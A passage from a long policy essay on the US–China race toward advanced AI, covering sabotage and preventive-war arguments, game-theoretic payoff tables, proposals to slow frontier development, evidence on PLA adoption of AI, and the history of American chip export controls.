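MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state threatens to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack. The saboteur therefore has to know about the project in time and be able to halt it.

RAND's Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr examined the proposal in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), and *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* gives several reasons to reject it. Without nuclear weapons, neither America nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for attacking. A country that reached superintelligence before its rivals acted could also prevent them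 from acting.

The objection about hundreds of targets applies more to bombing than to hacking. If America is six months ahead, a saboteur could restore parity by delaying its AI industry six months, without destroying it. But American companies would repair the damage and improve their security, and fear of another attack would give them a reason to work faster and in secret. Pimpale adds that sabotage only works early, since a leader with a large enough advantage will already have very capable AI.

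A state launches a preventive attack to stop power from shifting against it later. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios for how AGI might lead to such an attack. They consider war unlikely overall, but find that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. One plausible reason is that a country with a monopoly has more to lose and may expect AGI to help it win, while a country that is behind would be attacking a stronger opponent.

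If that is right, the country that is ahead may pose the greater danger. The newsletter Import AI quotes RAND's finding that the risk is highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military power, especially if they also think the first country to achieve it would keep its advantage. The argument for decisive advantage encourages these expectations.

### How belief in a decisive prize changes the game

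Game theorists use the stag hunt to explain why restraint can be stable. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. In the standard version, which appears in Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, each gets a payoff of 3 if both hunt the stag and 1 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 2. Neither gains by deserting a partner who hunts the stag, so they will cooperate if they trust each other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

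Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, show how one situation can turn into the other. Two countries each decide whether to develop AGI carefully or to race. The first to develop it gets A, and the other gets B. If either races, both pay a cost c, which represents risks such as losing control of AI or starting a war. A careful country facing one that races has a chance x of coming first anyway. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if:

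(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Suppose x is 0.2 and c is 2. If the two governments think the winner will get 6 and the loser 4, these are the expected payoffs, with America's first:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 5, 5 | 2.4, 3.6 |
| **America races** | 3.6, 2.4 | 3, 3 |

This is a stag hunt. If China holds back, America gets 5 by doing the same and only 3.6 by racing. Now suppose both governments come to believe that the winner will get 9 and the loser 1:

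| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | 5, 5 | 0.6, 5.4 |
| **America races** | 5.4, 0.6 | 3, 3 |

Racing is now the better choice whatever the other country does, so both race and each gets 3, although each could have had 5. The total prize of 10 and the risks are the same in both tables. Only the expected split has changed, and that expectation leads both countries to race even if it is wrong.

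The payoffs also show how much trust restraint requires. Holding back is worthwhile if the chance that the other country will hold back is greater than:

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) / c

In the first table, 30 percent confidence that the rival will hold back is enough for a country to hold back too. In the second, the threshold is 120 percent, which no amount of trust can meet. Inspections that prove a rival is holding back can therefore secure mutual restraint in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma they can do so only if they come with penalties.

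Graylin objects that the prisoner's dilemma assumes a single round without communication, whereas America and China can watch each other and respond over many years. Repetition helps cooperation in many games because players can punish a betrayal later. But Abraham and colleagues note that AGI arrives only once and ends the game, perhaps before anyone can punish a betrayal. I a simple version of their repeated model with the second table's numbers, if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, restraint is stable when it earns at least 0.04 a year more than racing alone in the meantime. If the chance is 50 percent, restraint has to earn at least 0.4 a year more. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI seems closer, and racing may well bring in more money than restraint in the meantime.

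Graylin prefers to describe the contest as a stag hunt, in which America chases the stag of superintelligence alone while China collects hares by putting ordinary AI to work. This is an unusual use of the model, because hunting the stag normally means cooperating, and a country racing alone to superintelligence is not cooperating. Graylin concedes that the national security side of the contest is probably closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

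*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which America and China would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. Adding wonder weapons, repeated rounds or the chance to strike first makes the rivalry worse. Root's results and those of Abraham and colleagues differ on whether repetition can help, so relying on it would be unwise. In both models, large shared dangers can make cooperation possible.

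In an older model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), each team chooses how much safety to give up to finish first. More hostility between teams increases the chance of disaster, because losing to a hated rival seems worse. More information about who is ahead also increases it, since a team that knows it is slightly behind may take a larger risk. Inspectors might therefore do more good by confirming that each country is doing safety work than by revealing its exact progress.

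The two countries are not equals, although the tables treat them that way. Abraham and colleagues also mention that a country in second place might benefit from the leader's work. Chinese companies have done this through published research and distillation. If copying stays that easy, B is close to A and there is less reason to race.

### What people recommended in a simulated race

RAND tested some of these ideas in an exercise called Two Moonshots, which it ran six times. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports the results. Participants played advisers to the American president and first learned that China's Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government support, claiming that its own system had reached AGI.

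Participants had to judge whether either claim was credible. Many wanted to help American companies with investment, looser energy rules and access to sensitive or classified data. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures. Participants who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hinder China's. Those more concerned about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

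People in the same crisis chose differently depending on how large they thought the prize was, as the payoff tables would predict. The evidence is modest because the participants were not making real decisions, and nobody can infer from their discussions what Chinese leaders would do. The exercise still suggests that a company's unproven claim to have reached AGI could push a government towards racing.

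### Whether a lead buys time

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead is the best hope for safety. He considers a treaty fanciful, because either country would be too tempted to break it and rush to superintelligence. But a country two years ahead could stop for six months to make sure it can control its AI. With a lead of two months, he writes, it would have no margin. America's present lead is three to eight months, so a six-month pause would use up most or all of it.

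A leading country also has to be willing to give up some of its lead to take precautions. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes how American politicians use fear of China as a reason to remove safeguards. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which supporters said America needed to win the race. The ban never became law. Scharre of CNAS warns that armed forces may cut corners on testing if they believe they are racing. In these cases competition leads to haste, even though America is ahead.

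Dario Amodei proposes that America use some of its lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He also asked Washington to hold China back by not selling it powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and by cracking down on smuggling and remote access to data centres, according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

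*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the idea into legislative proposals in November. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists principles that include risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators who work inside the companies and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Under the speed limit, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. The company has also delayed some training, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

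By Raschka's measure, America led by 93 days in early December. If a wait of 60 to 90 days delayed the next model by the same amount, it would use up between two-thirds and nearly all of that lead, or between a quarter and just over a third of an eight-month lead. The real loss should be smaller, since researchers and older models could keep working during the wait, but it could recur with every new generation.

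Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects that slowing down helps Beijing. This objection is stronger if China can keep its present pace than if chip controls slow it too, which is why Amodei wants to combine a slowdown with chip controls. But that combination would require China to accept a lasting disadvantage while America decides how fast to go, so the restraint would not be mutual. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if America gained the overwhelming lead Amodei wants. Beijing first responded to the plan by calling it a Cold War script. If Beijing also believes that such a lead would be decisive, it has reason to race harder or turn to sabotage, however careful American companies are.

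American companies compete with each other as well as with China. A six-month national lead does not give a company six months to spare if a domestic competitor is only weeks behind. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic's AI is improving twice as fast, alongside Amodei's calls to slow down. A legal limit on the pace of development could give companies time they would not take individually, provided it bound all of them.

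In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that America make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against new AI-enabled weapons, so that it could cope whoever reached AGI first. In the payoff tables, this would raise B, the loser's share. If the winner still gets 9 but better defences raise the loser's share from 1 to 4 for both countries, the game becomes a stag hunt again, and a 75 percent chance that the other side will hold back is enough to justify holding back.

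America could start building such defences without China's agreement or any inspections. But the strategic situation would change fully only if China were equally secure, and China might mistake some American defences, especially missile interceptors, for preparations to attack. The Rideout strategy also does not limit the pace of AI development, so it does less than Amodei's speed limit to keep a hurried developer from losing control of its system.

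## Whether China would gain a military edge

AI could well add to China's existing advantage in building weapons cheaply and in large numbers for a war near its own coast. There is much less evidence that AI would help China command its forces better than America does. Most public information about AI in the PLA comes from purchasing documents, which show what its units want but seldom what they use.

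### The argument from parity

Premise 4 does not require China to be ahead in AI. In the January 2025 passage quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, Amodei wrote that even at parity China could probably direct "more talent, capital, and focus to military applications". He argued that this, combined with China's large industrial base, could give it a commanding lead in far more than AI.

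In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Anthropic's head of national security, Chhabra (2025), told the Senate that China's manufacturing and defence industry is more than twice the size of America's and that China can build over 200 times as much shipping. Chhabra also warned that America might use up its munitions within weeks of a war starting.

If China and America gained equally from AI, the balance of power would not change. The parity argument therefore holds only if AI makes some assets matter more than others, which is plausible. America's advantages include experienced officers, good weapon designers and skilled programmers, and AI could give China substitutes for all of them, but it could not give America shipyards, at least until robots can build them.

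The industrial figures need some care, though, because most of China's shipbuilding capacity is in merchant yards, which would take time to convert. The two countries' spending on weapons is much closer. According to *China outspent US on military equipment for third straight year* (2026), a Washington consultancy estimates that the PLA bought $158 billion of equipment in 2024, about $6 billion (4 percent) more than the Pentagon. America still spends far more on defence overall. But China could buy much more in a war, and Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026*, thinks China is probably getting better at mobilising civilian resources for military use.

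### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic developed the argument in its May 2026 paper, which describes two possible worlds in 2028. In one, Washington has tightened chip controls and stopped most distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. If an American company then releases a model as big an advance as Mythos Preview was, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects a lead of that size to deter aggression.

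In the other scenario, the United States has left the loopholes open and Chinese models are a few months behind American ones. China adopts AI faster than the United States does, in both its economy and its armed forces, and the balance of power shifts towards China. Chinese military hackers get into more of the world's critical infrastructure.

The lag in the second scenario is about the same as today's, but the speed at which China adopts its models would change, so the military claim depends more on adoption than on the models. Anthropic supports this claim by saying that a government with a new capability in targeting, hacking or controlling drone swarms can field it "in weeks, not years". If that is true of any government, it applies to the US too, and the paper gives no measurements of how fast either country fields new capabilities.

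A 12-month lead would not be new. In answers to Congress, Anthropic (2025) estimated that DeepSeek's R1 had temporarily cut the US lead from 18 months to six. The 18-month lead gave the US no obvious military power over China, although models then were far weaker than those Anthropic expects in 2028.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because its models compete with cheaper Chinese ones and it needs the same scarce chips that Chinese companies want to buy. But it also gives up some revenue for its position by refusing to serve companies that are majority-owned by Chinese firms. Nvidia, which says the PLA does not need its products, would earn more if Washington relaxed the controls. These interests are a good reason to look at evidence from outside both companies.

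### What the PLA wants from AI

Chinese military writers divide the modernization of their forces into three stages. Mechanization brought modern machinery, informatization added networks and data, and intelligentization adds AI. The PLA is working on the last two at once. Its doctrine treats information as the decisive element of war and aims to paralyze an enemy by striking its sensors, communications and command posts. AI is supposed to find those weak points and speed up the decision to attack them.

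*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a CSET study, covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. One unit wanted a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others wanted software that predicts political unrest from news and social media, or sensors that detect American ships and submarines. Other requests were for deepfakes and ways to counter American satellites.

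Most of the budgets were small, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. The researchers see this as a sign of widespread experimentation. They had no access to classified documents, so the PLA's most important projects are probably missing from their data.

Many armed forces want AI that helps commanders make decisions, but the PLA also hopes it can compensate for an officer corps it considers weak. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, adds that Chinese strategists distrust the PLA's chain of command and fear that it could not keep up with a fast-moving war.

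### From tenders to fielded systems

A tender shows that a unit wants something, a contract award shows that a supplier has promised it, and a prototype shows that it can work at least once. Only routine use by ordinary units changes what an armed force can do, and public evidence about the PLA is thinnest on such use.

There are many tenders for language models. A Reuters report carried by Taipei Times (2025) in October found that a dozen PLA tenders from that year mentioned DeepSeek's models, while one mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. The same month, Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents for DeepSeek-based tools from the previous six months.

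McFaul and Bresnick describe several of these requests in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In March 2025 a unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber range, a practice network for hackers, that would use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Another unit wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. A more ordinary request, from August 2025, was for translation, document drafting and the analysis of flight paths.

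*China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) summarises the House committees' November report. According to the report, China's military had explored running several Chinese companies' models on isolated networks, where the models would write software and operate as agents. It was also interested in using AI to write medical records. People linked to a military cyber intelligence unit visited the headquarters of Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, several times, most recently in August. The visits suggest a direct channel between the unit and the company, but nobody has disclosed what they discussed.

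*Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reviewed more than 80 academic papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained Chinese systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Distillation therefore helps the PLA directly as well as through commercial labs. But research comes before procurement, and a paper or patent doesn't show whether any unit has the resulting system.

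Anthropic's paper says the PLA has "deployed" DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms and support hacking. Public tenders show only that PLA units asked for such systems. China would presumably hide its best working systems, so the lack of public evidence is not a good reason to assume they don't exist.

The tenders allow a rough test of the claim of "weeks, not years". DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and the Anhui unit asked for its cyber range in March. If the supplier took the usual three to six months, the unit would have had the system five to eight months after the model's release, with training still to follow. That is much longer than the claimed weeks, though still much faster than the adoption of electricity.

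Suppose America is six months ahead in models but takes 12 months to field one, as slow certification might require, while China takes five to eight months. By the earlier formula, the window between the two armed forces would run from minus one month to plus two, so both would get AI of the same quality at almost the same time. This calculation relies on a single small purchase of a network for practising hacking, which is much easier to introduce than new software for a warship.

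### How much computing power the PLA needs

In a December 2026 interview for Martin and Al-Waheidi (2026), *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert*, Gregory Allen, who helped develop AI weapons at the Pentagon, argued that advanced American chips reaching China could threaten American military superiority. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and does not need them. The purchasing records show that PLA units have tried to buy them, which contradicts part of what Huang said.

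WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) examined more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 name a particular AI chip. Nvidia's A100, which Washington banned from sale to China in October 2022, appears in 177 records, and the newer H100 appears in 58. The largest contract, worth about $55 million, was for a cluster of 474 computers at the National University of Defense Technology. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted American chips for about $1.7 million in just over six months.

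Some of the Chinese military's computing purchases are smaller than they sound. In July 2024 a PLA unit asked for 10 million core hours on a supercomputer. That equals about 1,140 processor cores running for a year, which some 20 ordinary servers could provide. WireScreen also found a military contract worth about $2.8 million for rented time on AI chips. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, that would rent about 160 chips for a year.

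No source gives the total number of chips, but the records allow a rough estimate. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to run versions of DeepSeek and Qwen. Assuming each computer in the largest cluster held eight chips, the total would be about 12,000 if each of the 540 records was for 16 chips, and about 58,000 if a typical order was for 100.

Estimating the number of chips from their military uses gives similar numbers. The DeepSeek version in that request has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. That just fits in the memory of two H100s, so 16 chips could run up to eight copies. Giving 1,000 units 16 chips each would take 16,000 chips. AI agents could need far more. If each agent used a whole H100, which is a generous allowance, 100,000 agents working day and night would need 100,000 chips.

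Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's chip output in 2026 will total about 880,000 H100 equivalents. Chips with Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory account for only about 115,000 of these.

| Military use | H100s needed | Share of Huawei's 2026 output | Share of output with Chinese HBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded purchases, 16 chips per order | 12,000 | 1% | 11% |
| Recorded purchases, 100 chips per order | 58,000 | 7% | 50% |
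| Language models for 1,000 units | 16,000 | 2% | 14% |
| 100,000 AI agents | 100,000 | 11% | 87% |

The estimate counts every chip as an H100, although many were A100s, which are about a third as fast, but it also leaves out secret purchases. Even if the true number were several times the lower figure, Huawei could meet the PLA's present needs, provided Beijing put the PLA ahead of commercial customers. Chips made entirely from Chinese parts would be enough for current uses, but not for a very large force of AI agents.

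Many weapons don't need advanced AI chips. Bresnick points out that computer vision, which lets a drone recognise a tank, often runs on simpler hardware. Many PLA tenders require domestic technology. Units that still ask for Nvidia chips probably do so because their software already runs on them and Huawei's chips are harder to use.

An Nvidia spokesperson, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*, said that advanced AI systems usually need at least 100,000 chips, far more than appear in the PLA's records. This is a reasonable objection to the idea that the PLA is building its own frontier model with smuggled chips, but the PLA doesn't need to build one, because Chinese companies train models and publish the results. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), written for a commission that advises Congress on China, finds that this open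 approach keeps Chinese companies close to the frontier despite their shortage of compute.

The PLA therefore depends on American chips mainly through civilian companies. DeepSeek trained its models on Nvidia chips, and a PLA unit can run them on Huawei chips. Allen's warning is more convincing for chips that reach China's commercial labs than for chips the PLA buys directly.

### Obstacles inside the PLA

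In its latest annual report on China's armed forces, published in December 2025, the Pentagon calls their recent growth "historic" (Noury 2025, *China's military buildup makes US increasingly vulnerable, DOD says*). China's leader, Xi Jinping, has set a goal for 2027 that includes being able to fight and win a war over Taiwan. The Pentagon thinks the armed forces are still making progress towards it, even though Xi has removed many senior officers (Erickson 2026, *Latest Pentagon Report*).

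Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026) examine the PLA's weaknesses in *Peace Disease*, a CSIS study. They interviewed sailors, pilots and soldiers from the United States and several Asian countries who have dealt with the PLA at first hand. The title is a Chinese phrase for what happens to an army that has not fought for a long time, and China's last major war was against Vietnam in 1979. Because the study focuses on weaknesses, it is not a balanced comparison with the American military. *Peace Disease* also says that any armed force, including the American one, would struggle in a war against another great power.

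Several of these weaknesses would make AI harder to use well. Each PLA unit has both a military commander and a political commissar, who may disagree when software requires a quick decision. The PLA also has trouble with dynamic targeting (finding and striking targets that were not on a list beforehand). AI might help the PLA a great deal here, since the Maven platform speeds up this kind of work for American forces. But Maven also took years of exercises with real units.

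Corruption could damage the data that AI learns from. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates, invented maintenance records and doctored evaluations among the PLA's problems. A model trained on such records would overestimate how many aircraft can fly and how many crews can fight. PLA writers already complain that good data are scarce, as Wang and colleagues reported, and that many commanders know little about AI. An officer who doesn't understand a system may trust it too much or ignore it. Political purges give officers another reason to avoid unusual decisions.

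The PLA's networks are a further weakness. The PLA has issued tenders for AI that detects intruders and protects communications, which suggests that it worries about intrusions and the security of its communications. Jones and colleagues advise American forces to attack these networks early in a war to spread confusion among Chinese headquarters. A force that relies on AI to make up for inexperienced officers would suffer badly if it lost its network connections.

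Analysts disagree about how much these problems matter. Heath (2025), in *The Chinese Military’s Doubtful Combat Readiness*, argues that the PLA's main job is to keep the Communist Party in power, and that it has not proved it can turn good weapons into fighting strength. Tirk (2026), in *The PLA Is Intended to Fight and Win Wars*, argues that the PLA is meant to fight. The purges fit both views, because official explanations accuse the removed officers of corruption and of weakening the party's control, but also of damaging the PLA's ability to fight. Heath acknowledges that Chinese forces often inflict heavy losses on American ones in simulated wars over Taiwan.

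### Ding's objections to Anthropic

Two weeks after Anthropic's paper appeared, Jeffrey Ding disputed seven of its assumptions in his newsletter, ChinAI. Three of them matter most to whether China would gain a military edge.

One claim is that new capabilities spread almost at once. Anthropic's evidence for "weeks" is a discussion of the war in Ukraine, where developers had cut the time needed to build and test new systems to a few weeks. Ding replies that people have exaggerated the role of AI in the drones used there. Ukraine's engineers also get daily feedback from the front, which the PLA lacks because it isn't fighting a war.

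Ding also cites an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any of its code by hand. For a time they had to spend every Friday cleaning up the AI's poor work, and they had to reorganise their jobs around supervising it. Ding expects similar changes to take much longer in an army. The example supports his point about the need to reorganise, but it also shows a small team adapting quickly, and small teams do much of the work in cyber operations.

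Ding also rejects the assumption that China would be better at adopting AI if the two countries' models were about equal. In a forthcoming *Security Studies* paper, he measures how efficiently each country shares technology, facilities and staff between civilian and military work. He finds that China lags "significantly behind" the United States, despite its official policy of military-civil fusion. This is the most direct challenge to Amodei's parity argument, which assumes that the Chinese state can steer civilian talent into military work.

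CSET's evidence on suppliers complicates that finding. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* identified 1,560 organisations that won AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 that won at least two, nearly three-quarters were firms with no declared state ownership, and CSET reports that two-thirds of these firms were founded after 2010. State companies and defence institutes still made up 11 of the top 15 suppliers. The PLA is clearly buying from new companies, but Ding's measure concerns how well the two sides work together, and the number of suppliers is little evidence of that.

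The third assumption is that if a Chinese company had built a model like Mythos first, Beijing would have had first use of it against American infrastructure. Ding grants this some validity, because Chinese rules require companies to report software flaws to the government. But he adds that the rules are vague about who must report what, and that the ministry in charge may be unable to handle so many reports. He also doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders. Anthropic's own paper reports that Mythos Preview helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security flaws in a month than in all of 2025. However, an attacker with several months' head start could do serious harm before such fixes reached everyone.

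Ding's remaining objections are to the paper's wider case. He notes that Amodei once expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, while the paper forecasts it by 2028, and jokes that it is always two years away. He thinks there are more than two possible futures, and that keeping pace in AI would not let China spread authoritarian rule, much as the internet failed to spread democracy. He doubts that a large American lead makes AI safer, and warns that tighter chip controls could hurt cooperation on safety. He also says that Anthropic, which paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, is in a poor position to complain about distillation. That may be a fair criticism, but it does not affect whether distillation helps China.

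A reader commented under the newsletter that Ding barely considers the possibility of AI improving enormously in a short time. Ding does mention that self-improving AI could spread faster than earlier technologies, but he gives this little weight. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which strengthens the reader's point. But faster improvement does not by itself speed up adoption, and the Anhui example suggests that the PLA takes months to acquire even simple systems.

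They disagree mainly about whether AI will remove the need for slow reorganisation. If AI agents can do most of the reorganising, history is a poor guide and Anthropic's fear of a sudden shift is reasonable. If people still have to change how they work and whom they trust, Ding is probably right that the effects will take many years. On that timescale, China's weaknesses in adoption would matter more than a few months' difference between models.

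### Where an edge is most likely

The best-supported case for a Chinese military edge is that China could field large numbers of drones. It has the factories, the PLA is asking for software to control swarms, and numbers can outweigh quality in battle. The drones can also use small models on simple chips. But the advantage comes mostly from industry, and China would have much of it even if its language models were two years behind. AI would add to it by letting fewer operators control more aircraft. The PLA requested a system to manage more than 80 at once for this purpose, but nobody outside the PLA knows whether that system works in battle, under jamming.

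AI could change cyber operations sooner than other military operations. Chinese military hackers can adopt a new open-weight model without waiting for factories or a change in doctrine, and the PLA's tenders show that they want to. The Chinese cyber threat is therefore very likely to grow, but China is less likely to gain an edge over the United States while American models are months ahead, unless American agencies take much longer than the PLA to put their models to use.

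The case that China would gain an edge in command is the weakest. The PLA badly wants one, but the weaknesses it hopes to fix with AI also make AI harder to use. American forces have years of practice with Maven and have used it in war. China could catch up, and software that only prevented its commanders' worst mistakes would be valuable, but either would only narrow an American advantage.

A war over Taiwan would be fought under the conditions that suit China best. Jones and colleagues think the PLA is most dangerous within the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines, and increasingly dangerous out to the second, which includes Guam. China can use large forces there because it is close to home, while America has to cross an ocean. AI could help the PLA find ships and direct missiles and drones against them.

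Even there, the value of AI depends on the kind of campaign. One option that Erickson discusses in War on the Rocks is to cripple Taiwan's defences and leadership with precise strikes by several services at once. The Pentagon expects the PLA to struggle to coordinate these strikes and assess the damage fast enough. Good AI could help with both tasks, so better command would matter most here. Submarines are a harder problem. Jones and colleagues call undersea warfare the Chinese navy's "Achilles' heel", and the PLA's requests for AI that finds submarines have not yet led to any known success.

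A regional edge of this kind could decide Taiwan's future, which is reason enough for Washington to worry. But it would still be far from the commanding global lead that Amodei described. The PLA has few overseas bases and limited ability to move troops and supplies over long distances, and better AI models would not quickly fix either problem.

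## Whether chip controls change the outcome

American export controls have left Chinese companies with much less computing power than they would probably have bought in an open market. Smuggled and rented chips have made up part of the shortfall, and the controls have also given Chinese chipmakers customers who used to prefer Nvidia. Whether premise 5 holds depends on the balance between these effects, and on how soon AI will matter enough for the benefits of a delay to outweigh the drawbacks of the controls.

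Chhabra told the Senate that the important question is where the competition would stand without the controls, however imperfect they have been. Nvidia's past sales provide a basis for a rough guess. In late 2023 the company told investors that China and a few other restricted countries had been buying 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre products. If China had gone on to acquire a fifth of the world's AI compute, at America's expense, America would now have about three times as much as China instead of about seven times as much. The formula for lag in months, with g at 13, would then predict an American lead of five months instead of nine, so the controls would account for roughly four months. Nobody knows how much Chinese companies would have spent, so the true figure could be well above or below four months.

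### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. An exporter must check what the product is, where it is going, who will use it and for what, and needs a licence if any of these falls under a control. BIS nearly always refuses a licence under a "presumption of denial", but weighs each application under case-by-case review. It keeps an Entity List of organisations that need a licence for most American technology. It also claims authority over many foreign products made with American tools or software, so an American rule can stop a Taiwanese factory from making chips for Huawei.

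The main test for AI chips is a total processing performance (TPP) threshold of 4,800. BIS calculates TPP by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | What the rules did to sales in China |
|---|---|---|
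| A100 | 5,000 | Stopped them in October 2022 |
| A800 (an A100 with slower links) | 5,000 | Stopped them in October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Required a licence from April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,800 | Allowed them case by case from January 2026 |

Controls on chipmaking equipment work one step earlier, by limiting what Chinese factories can make. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Chhabra credits the first Trump administration with seeking the Dutch restriction that keeps these machines out of China, and the Biden administration with adding bans on other tools.

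### Four years of changing rules

The current system of US chip controls dates from 7 October 2022. Its chip rules covered all of China because Beijing's policy of military-civil fusion aims to give the armed forces the best commercial AI. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* concludes that the controls therefore could not target the military separately. Rasser and Wolf (2022), in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, thought the Biden administration got the scope, scale and timing right, despite some flaws.

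The first rule covered a chip only if it was fast and also had fast links to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the links and sold China the A800. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* adds that officials underestimated how much developers could do with large numbers of weaker chips. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* says DeepSeek's success encouraged people to argue that efficient software had weakened the case for chip controls. But Nvidia could legally sell the H800 in China until October 2023, so DeepSeek's success is also evidence that the rule's threshold was badly chosen.

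BIS dropped its link-speed test in October 2023. Scharre (CNAS, 2023) said the government had to cut off China's access to leading-edge chips without unduly constraining American businesses. Huawei had just surprised Washington with a phone containing a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, although the controls were meant to keep Chinese factories from advancing beyond 14 to 16 nanometres. In December 2024, BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, BIS also offered exemptions to countries that adopted similar controls, such as Japan and the Netherlands.

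The second Trump administration has both tightened and loosened chip controls. In May 2025 it announced it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system the Biden administration had issued in its last days. In December 2025 it agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 in return for a share of the revenue. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), BIS made this a formal rule on 13 January 2026, replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

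On paper, this was a large concession. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that such a change would shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese labs using H200s could match the performance of top American supercomputers, though training would cost about 50 percent more. Huawei does not plan to make a chip as good as the H200 before the end of 2027.

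Hardly any H200s had reached China by mid-July. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) also quotes him as saying "very small quantity". No exact count or later figure is public.

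In June 2026 the US government extended export controls from chips to models. It told Anthropic to get a licence before offering its two most advanced models to any foreigner, including foreigners living in America. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The models returned on 1 July, but the episode gave allies a reason to worry about relying on American AI.

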